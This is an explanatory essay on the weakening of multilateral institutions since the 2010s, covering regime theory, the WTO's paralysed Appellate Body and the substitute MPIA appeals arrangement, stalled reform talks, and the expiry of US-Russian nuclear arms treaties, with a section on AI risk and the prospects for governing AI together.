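# The weakening of multilateral trade and security frameworks since the 2010s and the prospects for governing AI together

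## What multilateral frameworks do and how they weaken

A multilateral framework is a standing set of rules, meetings or bodies through which three or more states coordinate their actions. Examples include the United Nations, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Many of the global frameworks date from the years after the Second World War, when the United States promoted an order built on treaties (Solana and Saz-Carranza, *What comes after multilateralism?*). A few two-state arrangements belong to the same history because wider regimes depended on them. These are the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, and the nuclear inspections that Argentina and Brazil carry out on each other.

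Since the 2010s, several multilateral frameworks have lapsed, lost members or stopped making decisions, while governments have begun to build new ones for artificial intelligence (AI). Latin American states have a stake in both developments. They bring cases at the WTO, wrote the first treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of an inhabited region, and now negotiate over AI with governments and companies that hold far more of the technology.

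### What states get from a framework

The political scientist Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) uses an example from economics to explain why governments that guard their autonomy accept common rules. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. Stopping the soot would cost the factory $10,000, while moving the drying indoors would cost the laundry $20,000. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that the two owners will arrive at the cheaper fix whichever of them the law favors. The factory's owner will clean up if the factory owes compensation, and if it may pollute freely, the laundry's owner will pay it between $10,000 and $20,000 to clean up.

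The bargain depends on enforceable liability rules, full information on both sides and no transaction costs. Keohane pointed out that none of these conditions holds in world politics. States therefore miss deals that would leave all of them better off, and they set up what he called regimes (shared principles, norms, rules and procedures) to make such deals possible.

Shared rules help with this even though no world government enforces them, because they make misbehaviour more damaging to the government responsible. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, a government that discriminated against one partner's goods was also breaking a rule that mattered to every other member, and the rules justified retaliation. Dispute settlement adds a body that decides who broke the rule, which keeps quarrels from becoming contests of strength. Verification lets parties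 check that others keep an agreement, through means such as inspections, data exchange or monitoring. It supplies the information that Coase's neighbours already had.

A framework also gives governments a place to bargain. It has a secretariat and scheduled meetings, and it groups related issues, so a government can concede on one in return for something on another. Keohane expected each additional issue to be easier to settle than the last, at least up to a point, because members do not have to renegotiate the basic rules every time.

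How much of this machinery a framework needs depends on the problem it addresses. Two states whose boats fish the same strait, for example, need a rule about which side to pass on. It hardly matters which side they choose, but a collision hurts both, so once everyone keeps right, nobody has a reason to stray. In a coordination problem like this, everyone gains from following the same rule, so the rule is largely self-enforcing.

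The same two states need to limit their catch. Suppose each earns 3 a season if both respect a quota and 1 if both overfish. If only one overfishes, it earns 4 and its neighbour earns 0. Each state now earns more by overfishing, whatever its neighbour does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both overfish and earn 1. This is a cooperation problem, in which each state gains by breaking a rule that would benefit them both.

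The quota can hold if the two governments face the same choice every season. If one cheats and the other responds by dropping the quota for good, the cheat gains 1 in the first season and loses 2 in every later season. This deters cheating only if both governments care enough about later seasons and each can see how much fish the other lands. The quota therefore needs someone to count fish on the docks, while the passing rule needs little more than a published notice.

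Morse (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Institutional Mimicry*, urges policymakers to identify which kind of problem they face before they copy a famous institution, and says they turn too readily to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for AI. AI poses both kinds of problem. A common format for reporting accidents resembles the passing rule, while a promise to hold back a profitable system until it has passed safety tests resembles the quota.

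### Treaties, soft law and overlapping bodies

A binding treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. Soft law consists of declarations, principles and codes that states endorse without legally binding themselves. The distinction can blur, and a text's legal form is a poor guide to how much it requires of states. Gowan (2018), in *Multilateralism in Freefall?*, counts both the Paris climate agreement and the UN's migration compact among recent non-binding bargains. The compact is soft law. Paris is a treaty, but it lets each government choose its own emissions target and does not legally oblige it to reach that target, which is presumably why Gowan included it.

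A plurilateral agreement binds only those members of a larger organization that join it. The WTO's agreement on government procurement is an example. Such agreements allow willing members to go ahead when the whole membership would not.

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. AI already has one. The UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) in February 2026. The panel (2026) lists a series of AI summits, technical standards bodies, a partnership at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a network of national AI safety institutes and an industry forum, and calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

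### Signs of weakening

Assessments of multilateralism differ. Solana and Saz-Carranza argue that the system as we know it can no longer support collective action. Debre (2022), in *Are international organisations in decline?*, finds only limited absolute decline since 1945, measured by the number of international organizations and their authority, membership and output. The evidence for relative decline is more suggestive, since speakers in the UN General Assembly's yearly debate mentioned these organizations most often in 1996 and have mentioned them less since.

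Narrower signs are easier to check. Public records show seven of them, each with its own way of misleading an observer.

| Sign | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked appointments | Seats filled against seats the rules provide; whether enough members remain for a quorum, the minimum needed to act | Short vacancies between terms are routine |
| Withdrawal | The formal notice of exit and the date it takes effect | Many threats and some announcements come to nothing |
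| Expiry without replacement | The end date in the text, and whether a successor is in force | Parties may go on respecting the old limits informally |
| Suspension of inspections | Inspections and data exchanges per year | The treaty can remain in force on paper; satellites may fill part of the gap |
| Unpaid dues | Sums owed against sums received, on the same date each year | Some governments pay late every year because of their budget calendar |
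| Deadlock under the consensus rule | Meetings that close without an agreed text; recorded votes on matters that members used to settle without one | Members sometimes block a text shortly before they strike a deal on it |
| Bypass by smaller groups | Agreements on the framework's own subject that its members make elsewhere | A smaller group may add to the framework's work and take nothing from it |

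Under the consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member present formally objects, so a single member can block it. A recorded vote, in which the organization publishes each state's choice, usually means consensus has failed. The veto in the UN Security Council also lets one state block a decision, but only the five permanent members hold it.

Some signs that a framework is weakening are unambiguous. The WTO's Appellate Body, an appeals court with seven seats, has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

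"Withdrawal" can mean a threat to leave, an announcement, or an actual exit. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) documents 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, based on news reports and archives. That is three or four a year across all countries and organizations, with no recent increase. By some calculations, governments never carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave. Most organizations impose a waiting period of six months to a year, during which a government can change its mind, as the first Trump administration did over the Universal Postal Union. About half of the states that leave come back later.

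The series stops in 2022, and the United States has since announced plans to leave an unprecedented 66 international bodies. Only a handful of these are formal intergovernmental organizations, and the country belongs to about 90 of those. Organizations usually survive a member's exit. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubted any general link between withdrawals and the death of organizations, though their 2026 brief adds that the risk rises when a founding member leaves.

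Bypass is the hardest sign to measure. Solana and Saz-Carranza estimate that multilateral institutions make up a quarter of today's global governance arrangements. Informal groups have multiplied, so that share would shrink even if the older institutions did as much as ever. Better evidence comes from looking at who handles the work in particular fields. Analysts at the GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, observe that today's peacemakers increasingly work with little reference to established international mechanisms and then struggle to make agreements last. In peacemaking, smaller groups have taken over work that the older bodies exist to do, and they do it with less support.

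### Legal existence and working effect

A framework can show several of these signs and still exist in law. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) measured the vitality of international economic organizations from 1950 onwards. About 52 per cent were functioning, about 10 per cent were essentially dead, and about 38 per cent were what Gray called zombies, organizations that still exist but are not truly active. A count of treaties in force would miss the zombies.

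International organizations die outright more often than many scholars have assumed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) found in *Death of international organizations* that more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations created since 1815 have died. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of organization, so their figures do not directly conflict.

*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) proposes two basic measures for telling a working organization from an idle one: whether it still convenes the people it is supposed to convene, and whether it produces what its mandate calls for. The measures can vary with the institution (for a court, the obvious one is cases resolved), and each organization is always compared with its own past. When both measures hold steady or rise, the organization is in a state of life. Meetings that continue while output falls point to stagnation,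 and a sustained fall in both points to decline. New kinds of output suggest change.

A multilateral body that stagnates can later be revived. The United States created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid, and the organisation lost its purpose when the aid wound down in the 1950s. Its members kept meeting but produced little until 1961, when they turned it into the OECD. An idle body keeps its legal authority and files at fairly low cost, so governments can use it again if political conditions change.

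A framework can also stay active while failing at its main purpose. Gowan, drawing on the historian Zara Steiner, recalls that the League of Nations stayed busy and useful as the Second World War approached, spreading new standards in medicine and industrial law. Steiner still judged it a failure because it could not manage the threat from Nazi Germany and its allies. Working effect therefore has to include whether a framework still influences its members on the matter they built it to address. This influence is harder to observe than meetings or reports, and assessing it often requires judging what states would have done without the framework.

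### Why AI risk raises the question

AI risk here means serious harm that can cross borders, whether from misuse of AI, accidents, military escalation or loss of human control over AI systems. The problem resembles Keohane's example of soot, because whoever builds or releases a system gets much of the gain and bears only part of the damage.

National borders do little to contain risks from software. The UN AI panel reports that in the spring of 2026, within a few weeks of testing, advanced models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw, in a system with a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Another was in video software used worldwide. People can use the same capability to repair such flaws or to exploit them. The developers limited access to these models,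 but a company can no longer do so once it publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run, because nobody can recall the copies.

AI systems are already very capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the independent evaluator METR, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. Publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of mostly software tasks, and the length doubles about every 3.6 months. In July 2026 the UN AI panel was still citing a doubling time of four to seven months. The panel's *Preliminary Report* warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, and that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it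 may be too late to act.

Few states have any direct control over AI. In 2025, according to the UN AI panel, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries together had 10 per cent. US institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and institutions elsewhere produced 13. Private companies built 91 per cent of these models, so firms make many decisions about testing, access and release. Most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

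The panel warns that competition among companies and countries could become a race to the bottom on safety, and thinks shared standards could help prevent it. As with a catch quota, someone would have to check compliance, but companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. The panel also cites an estimate by UN Trade and Development that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

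## The World Trade Organization and the loss of its appeals court

The WTO has 166 members, which trade under common rules and can bring complaints against members they think have broken them. It came closer than any other global organization to having a court whose rulings a losing government could not escape. The United States disabled that court by blocking appointments to its empty seats, without leaving the WTO or changing its treaties.

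### How a trade dispute ran before 2019

A government that thought a partner's tariff broke the rules had to ask for consultations first, and the two sides then had 60 days to settle. The complainant generally did not have to prove that it had lost trade. According to a WTO brochure, more than half of all disputes ended amicably without a panel.

If the talks failed, the complainant could ask the Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all WTO members, to set up a panel, normally of three people. The other side could block the first request, but the panel went ahead on the second unless every member opposed it. The panel heard both governments and reported whether the measure broke WTO rules.

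Either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body on points of law. According to the WTO, the Dispute Settlement Body appointed Appellate Body members to four-year terms, renewable once. Three members heard each appeal, and the rules gave them at most 90 days to decide it.

The final report went back to the Dispute Settlement Body, which adopted it unless all members, including the winner, objected. Adoption was therefore automatic in practice, whereas before 1995 the loser could veto a report. The losing government then had a reasonable period, usually no more than 15 months, to change its policy. If it did not, the winner could ask for permission to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's goods by an amount equivalent to the harm. According to the brochure, governments complied with about 90 per cent of rulings.

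This reversed form of consensus covered panels, reports and retaliation. Appointing judges still required ordinary consensus, so a government could block appointments even though it could no longer block rulings.

### How the seats emptied

The Obama administration was the first to use this power. In May 2016 it refused to reappoint Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, arguing that reports he had worked on went beyond what the disputes required. Members agreed on a replacement later that year, and the court returned to full strength.

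The Trump administration refused to let the selection of new members begin. Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández of Mexico finished his second term in June 2017, and nobody replaced him. Two more members had left by the end of that year. In February 2018, Director-General Roberto Azevêdo of Brazil warned the United States against paralysing the trade system (AFP, *WTO chief urges US to avoid paralysing trade system*, 2018). Another departure in September 2018 left three members, the minimum for hearing an appeal. The terms of two of them ended on 10 December 2019, and the last member left in November 2020.

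The Biden administration kept the block in place, and so has the second Trump administration. At regular meetings of the Dispute Settlement Body, a large group of members proposes to start filling the seats, and the United States declines. The hundredth refusal came in September 2026 (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). By 24 November there had been 102 (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). Colombia presented the proposal that day on behalf of 132 members, about four-fifths of the organization.

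### Washington's complaints and the replies

The legal complaints are older than the Trump administration and more specific than its rhetoric about China. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five that the United States has raised:

- The Appellate Body disregarded the 90-day deadline.
- People whose terms had expired went on deciding cases.
- It gave advisory opinions on issues that did not need settling.
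- It reviewed the meaning of members' domestic law, which Washington regards as a question of fact for panels.
- It claimed that its reports were entitled to be treated as precedent.

The charge of overreach underlies all five. The United States argues that WTO judges must apply the rules in a way that "adheres strictly to the text of those agreements", and that the Appellate Body instead created rights and obligations that members had never negotiated. At the October 2026 meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body, it identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

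A major source of the charge was a dispute over anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that a company sells for less abroad than at home. If the home price is $100 and the company makes two export sales, one at $90 and one at $110, the differences cancel out and on average there is no dumping. American officials used a method known as zeroing, in which they counted the $10 shortfall on the first sale but treated the difference on the second as zero. This gave $10 of dumping on $200 of exports, a margin of 5 per cent.

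The Appellate Body ruled against zeroing in a series of cases. The United States replied that no text forbids it, while its opponents pointed to the agreement's requirement of a "fair comparison". In a case that Mexico brought, a panel declined to follow the earlier rulings. The Appellate Body reversed that panel in 2008 and held that the same legal question should get the same answer unless there were cogent reasons not to. The United States saw this as a form of precedent. Defenders of the Appellate Body answered that traders need consistent rulings, and that no member would gain from arguing the same point again in every case.

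The American complaint about deadlines is plainly right, because the treaty sets a limit of 90 days and the Appellate Body often exceeded it. Its defenders cited a heavy caseload and longer appeals. They had a better answer to the complaint that Appellate Body members kept hearing cases after their terms expired. Since 1996, the working procedures had let departing members finish cases already under way, and WTO governments had tolerated this for two decades.

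Other governments also offered to meet several of the complaints. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision restating the 90-day limit and declaring that WTO rulings do not create precedent. The United States rejected it, arguing that restating the rules was of little use until members understood why the court had ignored them. Colombia, speaking for the 132, replies that the rules oblige members to fill vacancies as they arise, and that talks on reform do not suspend this obligation. The American complaints are a serious case for changing how the court works, but they do not explain why there should be no court in the meantime, unless Washington prefers having no court to having the one it had.

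### Appeals into the void

A government that loses before a panel still has the right to appeal. While an appeal is pending, the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt the panel's report, and with no judges to hear it, the appeal stays pending indefinitely. The loser therefore has no binding ruling to obey, and the winner has no basis for asking permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void".

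The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* counted 25 disputes with appeals pending at the end of 2022, including some appeals that governments had filed before the court closed. By April 2025, governments had appealed 32 panel rulings to a court that could not hear them, according to WTO figures cited in Wikipedia's article *Appellate Body*. The United States had brought two of those disputes and was the defendant in 11.

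One of the 11 concerned the tariffs that the first Trump administration put on Chinese goods. A panel ruled against the tariffs in September 2020, and the United States responded that the WTO could not hold China to account, according to AFP's *WTO 'completely inadequate' on China trade violations* (2020). The United States appealed the next month.

The United States also appealed in February 2026, after a panel ruled against tax credits that rewarded companies for using American content. The credits were part of the Inflation Reduction Act, the Biden administration's climate and energy law. In *Into the Void*, Naidu (2026) sees in that appeal a contradiction central to the reform debate, since the members that push hardest for new limits on other countries' subsidies have shown that they will avoid rulings against their own.

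Other governments have also appealed into the void. In EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), the EU protested that Indonesia had done so in a dispute over raw materials, despite the EU's repeated offers of a substitute appeal.

The possibility also affects cases that nobody has appealed yet. A panel reported in July 2026 on China's complaint about Turkish measures on electric vehicles, and the two governments have since asked more than once to delay adoption of the report while they negotiate. Settlements were always common at the WTO, but the losing side now bargains from a stronger position because it can block the ruling by appealing to a court that no longer functions.

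### The substitute appeals arrangement

In April 2020, 19 members, seven of them Latin American, announced the *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (WTO, 2020), or MPIA, to keep appeals available among themselves. The DSU is the WTO's treaty on dispute procedure, and its Article 25 has always let two members settle a dispute by arbitration. The MPIA's founders could therefore recreate an appeal process without the consent of the United States or any other member.

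When two participants have a dispute, they agree on the appeal procedure early, before either knows who will win. The panel gives its final report to both parties before other members see it. A party that wants to appeal then asks the panel to suspend its work, so that the report does not go forward for adoption, and files its appeal with arbitrators. Three arbitrators hear the case. They come from a standing pool of ten, according to WTO Plurilaterals, and have 90 days to decide unless the parties agree to extend the deadline. Their award binds both parties without a vote by other members, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply.

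*The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) describes what is new in the MPIA's appeal process. Pauwelyn was one of the arbitrators in its first case. Arbitrators may limit the length of submissions to meet the deadline, and they address only the issues necessary to resolve the dispute. Both features respond to American complaints about the old court, but the United States has not joined.

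The ministers' *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* of March 2026 (Global Affairs Canada, 2026) lists 34 participants, counting the EU as one. Eleven are Latin American: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. China, Japan and the United Kingdom also participate, but Argentina, India and Indonesia do not.

The European Commission says the MPIA covers 60 per cent of world trade. That figure probably includes all of the participants' trade, which would overstate the arrangement's reach, because it applies only when both sides of a dispute belong to it. Brazil can use it against China but not against the United States. Even with the EU's 27 states counted separately, the MPIA has 61 participants, fewer than half of the 132 members that ask every month for the old court to be restored. Some of those that have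 not joined may never expect to litigate, but others presumably like being able to block a ruling by appealing to a court that cannot hear the case.

The MPIA has also had little work. Its arbitrators issued only their second award in July 2025, in an EU case against China over intellectual property, according to a note by Aceris Law. The number is low partly because governments accept a panel's ruling once they know an appeal would actually be heard. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay inoperative for years and treat the MPIA as a stopgap that could one day serve every member. Van den Bossche sat on the Appellate Body until 2017.

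### Colombia and the frozen fries

The first award came from a small case over frozen fries. In 2018 Colombia put anti-dumping duties on fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The duties ranged from about 3 to 8 per cent, according to FreshPlaza, and applied to nearly 85 per cent of the EU's frozen fry exports to Colombia, worth some €19 million a year. The EU asked for consultations in 2019.

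According to Agence Europe's *Colombian anti-dumping duties on Belgian, Dutch and German frozen fries are illegal*, the two sides agreed in July 2020 to use the new appeal route, more than two years before the panel ruled. The panel found faults in how Colombia had calculated the dumping and judged the harm to its own producers. The formal notice of appeal, WTO's *Colombia* (2022), is dated 6 October 2022, four days before the panel's findings became public. In December, within the 90-day limit, the arbitrators upheld the substance of the EU's case.

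Colombia then revised the duties without removing them. The EU challenged the revision, and a second panel, limited to examining compliance, found in October 2025 that Colombia had not complied. Neither side appealed. If Colombia had still refused to comply, the EU could have sought permission to retaliate, but Colombia revoked the duties on 11 March 2026. The European Commission's *Access to Colombia's frozen fries market restored for EU exporters* (2026) calls this the first dispute to reach full compliance through the MPIA.

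The procedure worked at each point where an appeal into the void would have stopped it. Yet the duties stayed in place for more than seven years, and WTO rulings do not normally compensate exporters for past losses. The case was also easy in one respect, because Colombia speaks every month for restoring the Appellate Body and had little reason to undermine the substitute over a dispute about fries. It is still unclear how the arrangement would hold up in a dispute worth billions if the losing government cared less about the system.

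### Reform talks

Members agreed in June 2022 to review all of the WTO's functions and set 2024 as the target for repairing dispute settlement. Marco Molina, Guatemala's deputy ambassador, coordinated the dispute talks from early 2023 until his own government reportedly dismissed him a year later. His successor made some progress, but members missed the 2024 target. According to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE: WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026), members have converged only on improving developing countries' access to the system, and no movement on dispute settlement has been reported since December 2024.

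*WTO: Brazil takes helm at DSB* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the appointment of Brazil's envoy to chair the Dispute Settlement Body in April 2026 raised hopes. In September, members decided to begin by reviewing the history of the dispute settlement system. The October session covered other ways to settle disputes and a proposal to make panel reports final, which would prevent appeals to the defunct Appellate Body by abolishing the right to appeal. The United States objected when the chair summarized members' positions.

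Separate talks on everything else run on four tracks. One covers decision-making, including the consensus rule, and another covers foundational issues such as non-discrimination, the principle that a member must give every other member its best terms. The other two cover development and the "level playing field", meaning subsidies and other unfair competition.

WTO (2026) reported a shift towards substantive proposals in October, while Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM: Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) found members still debating how to run their discussions. The blog's account is more accurate. In Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026), Petter Ølberg, the Norwegian ambassador who had led the earlier round, described members as stuck and frustrated and volunteered that he was "not really" optimistic.

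### The fight over plurilateral agreements

Deadlock among all 166 members has pushed many governments towards plurilateral agreements. Such an agreement becomes part of WTO law only if the whole membership, including those who do not plan to join, agrees by consensus to add it to Annex 4 of the organization's founding treaty. An agreement to simplify investment procedures has 131 participants, 79 per cent of members. They have proposed adding it 12 times and failed each time, at least once because of India alone, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform* (2026).

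India argues that deals among only some members damage a system meant for all, and that investment lies outside the WTO's mandate. India is less isolated than the figure of 131 implies. In October 2026 the African, Caribbean and Pacific group circulated a paper that focused on limiting the harm plurilateral agreements could do, although 40 of the group's 64 members take part in the investment deal.

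India and others had also kept an agreement on electronic commerce out of Annex 4. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the agreement's 67 participants announced interim arrangements to bring it into force among themselves instead. The WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, accepted their request to act as depositary, the official who keeps the treaty text and records who has ratified it.

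The objections came from countries that are not usually on the same side. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that in July Pakistan objected to the use of WTO staff and institutions for a deal that members had never approved, but not to the deal's contents. The United States, which is not a participant, insisted that the deal was not a WTO agreement. In October, the United States argued that the Director-General had no authority to accept the deposit, and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026).

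Okonjo-Iweala defends her decision by citing general treaty law and the absence of any WTO rule against it. Mohamadieh (2026), in *The unravelling of the WTO's institutional sanctity*, counters that she has committed the WTO's money and staff to an outside agreement and broken with past practice. The Director-General has the stronger case on the depositary role itself, since a depositary's duties are mostly clerical. The planned committee and the Secretariat's support in disputes are harder to defend, because they would give participants much of what a place in Annex 4 provides, even though the consensus rule denies them that place.

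The Yaoundé conference settled little else. According to World Trade Scanner's *2028 WTO Meet may be in Riyadh*, ministers adopted three formal decisions, which covered small economies, special treatment for developing countries under rules for product and food standards, and the continuation of negotiations over fisheries subsidies. They produced no meaningful result on reform.

They also failed to extend the moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions such as software downloads, which members had renewed repeatedly since 1998. The United States and its partners said a proposal to keep it until the end of 2030 was acceptable to nearly all members, but the decision required consensus. The United States and a group of other members have promised one another since 8 May not to charge such duties. The General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences, met in October, and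 Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that the moratorium remained lapsed. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

### What still works, and the test of American tariffs

Much of the WTO's routine work continues. Its committee on technical barriers to trade, which deals with product rules such as labelling and safety standards, held its hundredth meeting in November 2026. Members raised 79 concerns about one another's regulations (WTO, *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting*, 2026). By raising a concern, a government can often get a draft rule changed without bringing a formal dispute. The practice of deciding by consensus also hampers this routine work. In May, members could not agree on chairs for 15 bodies under the council on trade in goods.

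Governments still bring disputes to the WTO. They launched 13 in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). Retaliation also remains possible when neither side appeals to the defunct Appellate Body, and WTO members have authorized the EU to retaliate against the United States in a dispute over olives.

The most valuable thing the WTO provides may be its tariff bindings, the ceilings that each member has promised not to exceed. A member that wants to raise a ceiling is supposed to negotiate compensation with the partners it affects. In April 2025 the United States ignored this procedure and put an extra tariff of at least 10 per cent on goods from almost every country. It set higher rates for many of them, which also broke with the principle of non-discrimination. Most other members kept their ceilings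 on one another's goods. The United States has now made changing the non-discrimination principle one of its priorities for WTO reform.

Brazil is testing what the system can do about such tariffs. In 2026 the United States placed an additional duty of 25 per cent on Brazilian products, with some exemptions, and another of 12.5 per cent over allegations about forced labour. Consultations in September failed. On 24 November Brazil asked for a panel and the United States blocked the request, which the rules allow it to do once. If Brazil asks again, it will almost certainly get a panel, and given the precedent of the China tariffs, it has a fair chance of winning. The United States could then block the ruling by appealing to the appeals court, which no longer functions. A 2022 Brazilian law lets the government retaliate in that situation without the WTO's permission, and the EU gave itself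 a similar power in 2021.

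## The end of nuclear arms limits between the United States and Russia

The WTO's treaties remain in force even though its appeals court does not work, but the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons have all ended. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and the last treaty, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections under New START had stopped almost six years earlier.

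### Two treaties that Washington left

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles could cross Europe in minutes, which left leaders almost no time to judge whether a warning was real. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991.

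In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it and later said the missile's range was just under the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. It also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty that August. Trump had also objected that China, which never joined, was free to build such missiles.

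The Open Skies Treaty let more than 30 states in Europe and North America fly unarmed planes with cameras over one another's territory at short notice, but it did not limit weapons. Every member could get the photographs, which mattered most to governments without good satellites. The United States left in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left a year later, after failing to get guarantees that the remaining members would not pass their photographs to the United States.

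### How New START worked

New START took effect in February 2011 and gave each country seven years to get down to three limits:

- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers.
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers.
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

New START did not cover warheads in storage or shorter-range weapons, so total arsenals were much larger. Russia has about 5,459 warheads and the United States about 5,177, including retired ones, according to Federation of American Scientists figures in NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*.

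New START counted warheads differently from its predecessor, the 1991 START treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), START counted launchers and assumed that every missile of a given type carried the same number of warheads, usually the most tested on that type. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so a missile built for eight but carrying three counted as three. This was more accurate but harder to verify, because satellites can count silos but cannot see under a missile's nose cone.

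Each bomber counted as one warhead because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day. Sixty bombers that could each carry 20 cruise missiles would have counted as 60 warheads, not 1,200.

Verification began with each country declaring, twice a year, its totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and each country had to notify the other when one moved between declared sites. Each country could check much of this by satellite, and the treaty forbade either one to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

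Inspectors then checked some of the declarations in person, up to 18 times a year. The limit was ten visits to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places such as storage depots and repair plants. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect secrets, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them.

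Inspecting one missile per visit is much better at deterring large-scale cheating than at catching a few extra warheads. Suppose that one missile in ten secretly carried an extra warhead, and that inspectors picked ten missiles at random in a year. The chance of missing the cheating every time would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the risk of exposure would be about 65 per cent in the first year and about 96 per cent over three years. If only one missile in a hundred carried an extra warhead, the risk in the first year would fall to about 10 per cent.

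A joint commission met at least twice a year to settle disputes over the rules. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article from the American Society of International Law.

### How verification stopped

The parts of the treaty that let each side check on the other stopped between 2020 and 2023, while the limits ran until 2026.

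| Part of the treaty | How it ended |
|---|---|
| Inspections | Both countries paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume in August 2022. |
| Joint commission | Russia called off the session due in November 2022 and agreed to no others. |
| Twice-yearly data | Russia made its last declaration in September 2022. The United States withheld its own from March 2023. |
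| Notifications | Russia stopped on 28 February 2023 and the United States on 1 June. |
| Numerical limits | They expired on 5 February 2026. |

Russia argued in 2022 that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out, and it used a clause on temporary exemptions to close all its sites to inspection. The United States replied that Russian inspectors were free to come, and that the clause covered only particular problems at particular sites. The American reading fits the wording of the clause more naturally.

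In February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty, but Moscow promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States said the suspension had no legal force and withheld data and notifications as what it called countermeasures, although it published its overall totals that May.

Russia last declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, so even a small increase could have put it over. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department could not certify that Russia had complied in 2024. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year, but had high confidence that there was no large-scale excess. Because this judgement comes from the government that was accusing Russia of violations, it is fairly good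 evidence that the limits roughly held without inspections, at least for the first two years.

### Why no successor followed

New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which Biden and Putin used in 2021, so it could not lawfully be extended past February 2026. At a UN conference in August 2022, both governments were ready to promise talks on a successor, but Russia blocked the draft text containing that promise for other reasons. The two governments have not negotiated on a successor since Russia invaded Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026).

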